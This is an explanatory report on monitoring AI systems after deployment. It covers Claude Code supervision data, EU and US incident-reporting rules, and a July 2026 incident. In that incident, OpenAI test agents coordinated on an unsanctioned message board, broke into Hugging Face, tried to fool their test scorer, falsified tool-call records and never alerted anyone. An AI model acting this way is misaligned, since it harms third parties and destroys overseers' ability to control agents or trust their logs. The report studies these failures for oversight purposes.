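In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow a whole session. It measured turns, the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the moment when the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 1 in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Supervision changed with experience:

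| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but step in more often while the agent is working, which suggests that many still pay attention. But the number of interruptions is a poor measure of dangerous behaviour. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

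Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by customers' own agents. Claude judged that 73% had a human involved in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Some actions may have been simulations, and some customers may have had people checking the work where Anthropic couldn't see them.

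Anthropic also has no reliable way to group these calls into sessions, so it could calculate a rate per action but not per task. It might see an agent delete three files without knowing that someone had asked for a repair.

Approval prompts can cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that on several plans, the company has since replaced the prompts by default with a classifier that judges each action. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that in internal tests, the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers who clicked through prompts by hand, and that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions.

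Part of that ninefold change comes from a change in method, as when an airline raises x. If the software prompts for permission less often, sessions pause less often, even if the agent behaves as before. An analyst who used pauses to track risk would see a large improvement that might not exist.

### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without general internet access.

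About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and gained access to its internal systems and some private data. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

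OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
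| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage and another alert | Took the affected service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access on the 13th | Nothing, because it had not noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
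| 20 July | Investigators connected their findings with Hugging Face's | Informed Hugging Face, and told the public a day later |

Hugging Face had therefore shut the agents out six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover their role. In the hours between that alert and the first shutdowns, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The break-in at Hugging Face had started on a Saturday, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists faster alerts among its changes, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

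Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's report as an account of signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In June, its responders had already traced similar activity to the same kind of test.

Most of the agents' conduct in July crossed limits that OpenAI had set in advance. The first messages, in May, are a harder case because agents posted them using access that OpenAI had given them for another purpose, so their permissions did not block the messages. OpenAI is now developing escalation rules that specifically cover unauthorised coordination between agents.

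### Reconstructing the conduct of 1,200 agents

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Each transcript contained an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The chain of thought can partly explain why an agent acted, which flight data often can't do for a crew, but the reason an agent writes down may not be what produced the action.

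The investigators matched messages with the agents that wrote and read them. To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, they looked for the actions behind 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

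For motives, they chose 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits. Other AI agents read the transcripts and tagged every reason they found:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the program that scored the test, or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
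| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Restart or replace the program they were meant to exploit | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly looking for the scoring program, and about 30 for solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, calling it a primary driver. But it also says that most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

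The agents' chain of thought suggests that they were trying to fool the scorer, and hiding the answers better would do little to stop that. An analyst with only the network records would have seen an attack on Hugging Face and might reasonably have assumed that the agents were stealing answers.

METR also searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. Many agents had recognised in writing that the attack was outside their task.

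### What remained uncertain

The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They had no time to check the motive tags in detail. They noticed no deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out.

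The records were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed a false result or a different command from the one the computer ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are compatible only if OpenAI means that nobody altered the logs after they were stored, since an unaltered log can still contain a false result that an agent fed into it.

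Pilots can't normally change what an airspeed sensor records. For an agent, the closest equivalent would be a record made by a separate system that the agent cannot reach, such as the bank's list of payments or the network operator's list of connections.

A large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it had launched, beyond "tens of thousands". About 6% of them used the message board if there were 20,000, but only about 2% if there were 60,000. Without the total, nobody outside the company can compare this rate with the rate in the next test.

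METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded several larger questions, including how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a broader pattern. The Decoder reports that, to help answer the last question, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated.

### Judging the record in time

The investigation shows how much a detailed record can reveal afterwards, but it used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Clio, by comparison, summarised 100,000 conversations for less than $50. A company can afford such an investigation after a serious incident, but not for every agent every working day.

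Routine monitoring needs a cheaper way to check agents while they are still running. OpenAI already had a set of models that read other models' chains of thought and flag misconduct. These covered many training runs and most of the company's internal programming agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also tested the model that reviews risky actions for customers, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript examined.

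Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the tests and had used that knowledge to improve its monitoring techniques. It also gives no false alarm rate. Suppose 30,000 agents run for a day and the monitor wrongly raises an urgent alarm for 1 in 1,000 of them. If each of the 30 false alarms took 30 minutes to dismiss, staff would spend 15 hours on them. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A false alarm could therefore interrupt legitimate work, but the rule also removes the option of letting the run continue, which the on-call staff chose in June.

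A reviewing model can also misjudge what it reads. METR's analysis model described one agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it. A second reviewer suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. An airline's analyst would be unlikely to excuse a dangerous approach because other pilots had agreed to it. These models were writing summaries for researchers, not serving as dedicated monitors, so the example doesn't show how often a monitor would make this mistake. It is still a reason for a company to test its monitor on persuasive excuses as well as obvious attacks.

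Simple counts could have narrowed the search. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that worked on a task for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI could have tracked both measures without interpreting any messages, and stopped or inspected long runs on unsolved tasks first. A long run on such a task, like a fast landing approach, is often harmless, but analysts can use it to decide where to look. But customers also pay for agents that persist with hard problems, and nobody may know whether a new task has a solution.

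### Are agents closer to aircraft than chatbots are?

Agents fit the aviation model better than chatbots in some respects. An agent often causes harm directly, and its records can show the deleted file or the payment, whereas the harm from a chatbot's reply can depend entirely on what a particular reader believes or does next. The company can block some of an agent's harmful actions in advance, and it can usually stop the agent. No comparable limit would have caught GPT-4o's flattery, even though OpenAI's behaviour specification prohibited it.

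The advantage is smaller when a task is open-ended. Permissions limit what an agent may touch, but the deleted tests and the closed complaints show that they reveal little about whether the agent did the job. Deciding whether it did requires the same kind of judgement as grading a chatbot's reply, although the grader can at least compare the result with the user's request.

In other respects, agents are less like aircraft than chatbots are. A chatbot's user can close the window before acting on bad advice, but an agent may have taken hundreds of actions before anyone steps in. A monthly monitoring meeting, or even a legal duty to report incidents within days, would have come too late to prevent the July break-in. The agents also influenced each other. After one found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds joined within hours, so their actions, like the failures of Waymo's cars, were not independent.

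The comparison works best for an agent with one narrow job, such as the one that maintains the firm's website. The firm knows what it asked for, can count finished tasks and can check a sample of them by hand. It can also keep the network and payment records where the agent can't change them. The model's supplier may see only a series of separate commands.

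## EU and US rules on monitoring AI after release

Companies did much of the monitoring described so far voluntarily. Anthropic decided to build Clio, and OpenAI decided which of its agents its monitors would cover. The EU and three US states now have laws on what AI developers must track or report after release. Most of these duties apply only after a particular kind of event, like the federal crash reports for driverless cars, and few require a company to study ordinary use.

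### The monitoring plan for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires something close to flight data monitoring, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as hiring software and safety components in some regulated products. Under Article 72, the provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 72*). The provider uses the data, some of which may come from deployers, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It must set out how it will do this in a monitoring plan.

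Suppose a provider sells software that screens job applications. Its plan defines an event as any month in which the pass rate for women is below 80% of the rate for men. With invented numbers:

- Women: 300 of 2,000 pass, or 15%
- Men: 400 of 2,000 pass, or 20%
- Ratio: 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, which triggers the event

The provider has a standard record, a limit and a denominator, much like an airline. Someone still has to check whether the event is genuine, because the men and women may have applied for different jobs. But Article 72 doesn't set the 80% limit or require any numerical limit. The FAA also leaves many thresholds to airlines, but it gives them a list of about sixty events to start from. The Commission could offer similar help in its template for the monitoring plan, which is due by 2 September 2027.

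Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date for AI embedded in products is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay should give companies time to obtain the necessary standards and guidelines. However, if the Commission takes all the time it is allowed, the template will arrive only three months before the first deadline.

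Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the postponed requirements. The online copy of Article 73 published by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, still lists 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. A provider can't check a system against requirements that don't apply yet, so the monitoring duty probably has little effect until they do. The effect on incident reporting is less clear, since a provider could report a death without those requirements.

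### Serious incident reports

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
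- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) points out that the Act doesn't require providers to report an ordinary "incident". Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists a significant drop in accuracy and unexpected behaviour among the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction. If a drop in accuracy harms nobody, the provider may find it through its monitoring plan but doesn't have to report it under Article 73. The EU therefore leaves the provider to handle harmless precursors,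 as aviation largely leaves the airline to do.

After a report, the provider must investigate and correct the problem. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This matters more for AI than for most products because a company can replace a hosted model overnight, leaving investigators unable to test the original.

### The most advanced general-purpose models

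A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is usually not a high-risk system, so Articles 72 and 73 don't cover it. The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such risk. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or ordering a recall, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

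Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks "continuously" throughout a model's life, including by monitoring it after release. They also choose trigger points for extra tests, based for example on elapsed time, training compute or the number of users with access. If the tests, monitoring or incidents reveal a problem, they must assess the risk more thoroughly.

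The Code also gives a good reason to keep records before anything goes wrong. By the time a provider learns of a serious incident, information about what led to it may be scattered or overwritten. An aircraft's crash recorder has to be running before the crash for the same reason.

Signatories must also look outside their own logs by following media reports, research and incident databases, and by letting users and other companies report incidents, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). These sources could reveal some outcomes that a chatbot's logs don't record. For example, a provider may first learn of a user's suicide when the family contacts it.

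Providers must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious harm to health within 15 days, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). This template is separate from the one for the high-risk monitoring plan.

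The Code comes closer than any of the US laws to requiring continuous monitoring of general-purpose AI. But its monitoring concerns systemic risks, which are specific to the most advanced models. If an update made a chatbot's financial advice slightly worse, that might never count as a systemic risk. The Code's trigger points are also based on how a model is developed and released, whereas the events in an airline's flight data monitoring describe what happened during each flight.

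### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws follow a common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of the models.

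All three laws use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident". The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if someone is hurt or killed as a result.
2. Actual harm from what the law calls a "catastrophic risk".
3. A "loss of control of a frontier model" that kills or injures someone.
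4. Deception by a model, aimed at its own developer, to "subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has set up. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

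The deadlines and audits differ, as the California text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
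| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual independent audit | None | None | From January 2028, for large developers |
| State's first summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The shorter deadline could matter in an emergency, but only for an incident that meets the definition. None of the laws requires a company to analyse routine use by its customers. Incident reporting systems, which California's legislature wrote "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI, cover only impacts severe enough to report.

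Incidents this rare also can't reveal a trend. If one happens every ten years on average, the chance of a year with no reports is e^−0.1, or about 90%. If the rate doubles to one every five years, the chance is still about 82%. Developers also don't have to report how much people use their models, so the states' annual summaries will lack a denominator for calculating incident rates unless officials ask for one.

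A company could commit to more monitoring in its safety framework. If it promised to analyse samples of conversations every week, for example, it would then have to do so. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones, but a company can avoid this risk by promising less.

The Illinois audit has a similar weakness. An independent auditor must check whether the company has published the required documents and followed its framework. The auditor can look for evidence of weekly monitoring if the framework includes it, but a company whose framework omits it can pass without doing any. The Daily Herald reports that Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, compared it with the safeguards for air travel. But an airline's monitoring programme gives the FAA trends to review every quarter, while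 the Illinois auditor visits once a year and may see no usage data.

### A closed road and a delusion

In the first test case, a driverless car enters a closed road and nobody is hurt. In the second, a chatbot repeatedly confirms a user's belief that neighbours are spying on them, and the user becomes seriously ill.

| Rule | Car on the closed road | Chatbot and the delusion |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | No report | Usually no report |
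| EU, models with systemic risk | No report | Possibly, if the provider learns of serious harm |
| California, New York and Illinois | No report | Almost certainly no report |

The EU reporting rules don't cover the car's wrong turn because it caused no serious harm and because Articles 72 and 73 don't apply to AI in vehicles, which have their own EU safety legislation. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current wording of this exclusion, which also covers civil aircraft. Under the US state rules, the car's software would have to qualify as a frontier model, which is unlikely for a program that only drives. Even if it did, no reporting category would cover a harmless wrong turn. Vehicle regulators may still require a report under their own rules.

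The EU definition includes harm caused "directly or indirectly", so it could cover the chatbot's reply, which didn't injure the user by itself. A stay in a psychiatric hospital is plausibly serious harm to health. But the provider would need to know about the stay and have reason to suspect that the chatbot contributed, and the log alone would rarely be enough for that. A lawsuit or a call from a relative could start the 15-day reporting period. If a company sells the chatbot as a medical device, Article 73 has it report health harms under the rules for those devices instead.

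Under the state laws, one person's illness is far below the catastrophic threshold. Even if the user died, the company would have to report only if the death resulted from a "loss of control", which the laws don't define. The phrase more naturally describes a model that its developer cannot direct or stop, though it could arguably cover a chatbot that encourages suicide against its developer's rules.

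The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. It caused no known injuries, so only the fourth category seems likely to apply. OpenAI's agents were trying to fool the program that scored their test, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the scorer was not one of its "controls or monitoring", or that the agents' conduct did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The fourth category is the only one that can require a report before anyone is harmed, and it depends on several disputable judgements.

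### Proposals for auditors, data access and shared records

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for going further. It calls for independent experts to examine AI companies using confidential information, including the models' internals, training methods, governance records and interviews with staff. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI and self-harm. The social effects category would include the case of the deluded chatbot user, which the state laws do not cover.

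They describe four assurance levels and recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally. They say the most advanced companies should soon aim for level 2, at which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

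Brundage and colleagues also recognise that a finding can become out of date within days. They would therefore combine three kinds of review:

| What the auditors examine | When |
|---|---|
| Governance and safety culture | Periodically, in depth |
| New releases and serious incidents | After each event |
| Changes in a model's behaviour or configuration | Continuously, by automated checks |

An audit of GPT-4o from early April 2025 would have lapsed when OpenAI released the flattering version later that month. Automated checks would have caught the change only if they included questions that invite flattery. They would also test the model rather than study how people use it, like test-flying an aircraft every day but not recording its passenger flights.

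The proposal would let auditors choose their own measures, which makes it stronger than the Illinois audit. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and these organisations could gain business from mandatory audits. To address auditors' incentives, the proposal calls for an official body to oversee them, disclosure of financial ties, and research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

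*Evaluators inside companies* could see things a report leaves out. METR's investigation at OpenAI showed this on a small scale, but OpenAI set the scope, and the investigation took place only after the break-in. An evaluator with a permanent right of access could look at the alerts staff had dismissed that week.

Governments could also ask for usage data directly. The Omnibus already gives the EU's AI Office powers over systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office can demand information and inspect a company's premises, even before it opens a formal investigation. It could ask, for example, how often a classifier flagged replies before and after an update. But it makes such requests case by case, not on a regular schedule.

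A shared incident database would help with harms spread across many companies. If several chatbot providers each reported a similar death, officials might notice a pattern. The European Commission wants its reporting to fit with the incident monitor and common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). ASIAS, the US programme for sharing airline data, also includes routine flights, so its analysts can calculate incident rates. To calculate rates, an AI database would need the number of conversations as well as the incidents, and developers still couldn't count the use of models that other people had downloaded.

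### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Continuous monitoring can expose private conversations, and giving governments access would make this worse. Regulators could reduce the risk by asking for counts instead of text. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. The Omnibus confirms that EU privacy law applies to personal data that companies handle under the Act.

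Someone still has to check the counts and summaries, but this requires reading far fewer conversations than a company holds. If a provider reports that 2% of replies are sycophantic, an auditor who reads 1,000 random replies can estimate the true rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. The auditor could read them on the provider's premises, with names removed. Some privacy would still be lost, but much less than when OpenAI had to give 20 million conversations to the plaintiffs' lawyers in a lawsuit. The method works less well for rare dangers, because 1,000 replies would probably contain no examples.

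Cost is a stronger objection for a small company than for a large one. The state laws therefore reserve their most demanding duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risk. Companies may avoid duplicate incident reports, since all three state laws allow for a federal reporting standard to take their place. New York makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them.

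More detailed reports would be of little use if regulators didn't have time to read them. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff and assumed that the rules would cover 5 to 15 providers, which would mean at least six people for each provider. But they warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the training threshold. With 300 models, each member of staff would have to cover three. The chairs proposed updating the threshold to keep the focus on the most advanced models.

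Trade secrets are easier to protect. The state laws let companies redact published documents but require them to explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. In Illinois, the auditor sees the unredacted versions, and the company can require on-site review and forbid copying or note-taking. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers.

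Companies may still fear the consequences of reporting a problem. The states exempt incident reports from public records requests, but unlike the FAA with airline monitoring data, they don't promise to keep the reports out of enforcement. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission applies the same principle to high-risk systems, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* expresses doubt that it will hold in practice. A company that shares this doubt has a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.
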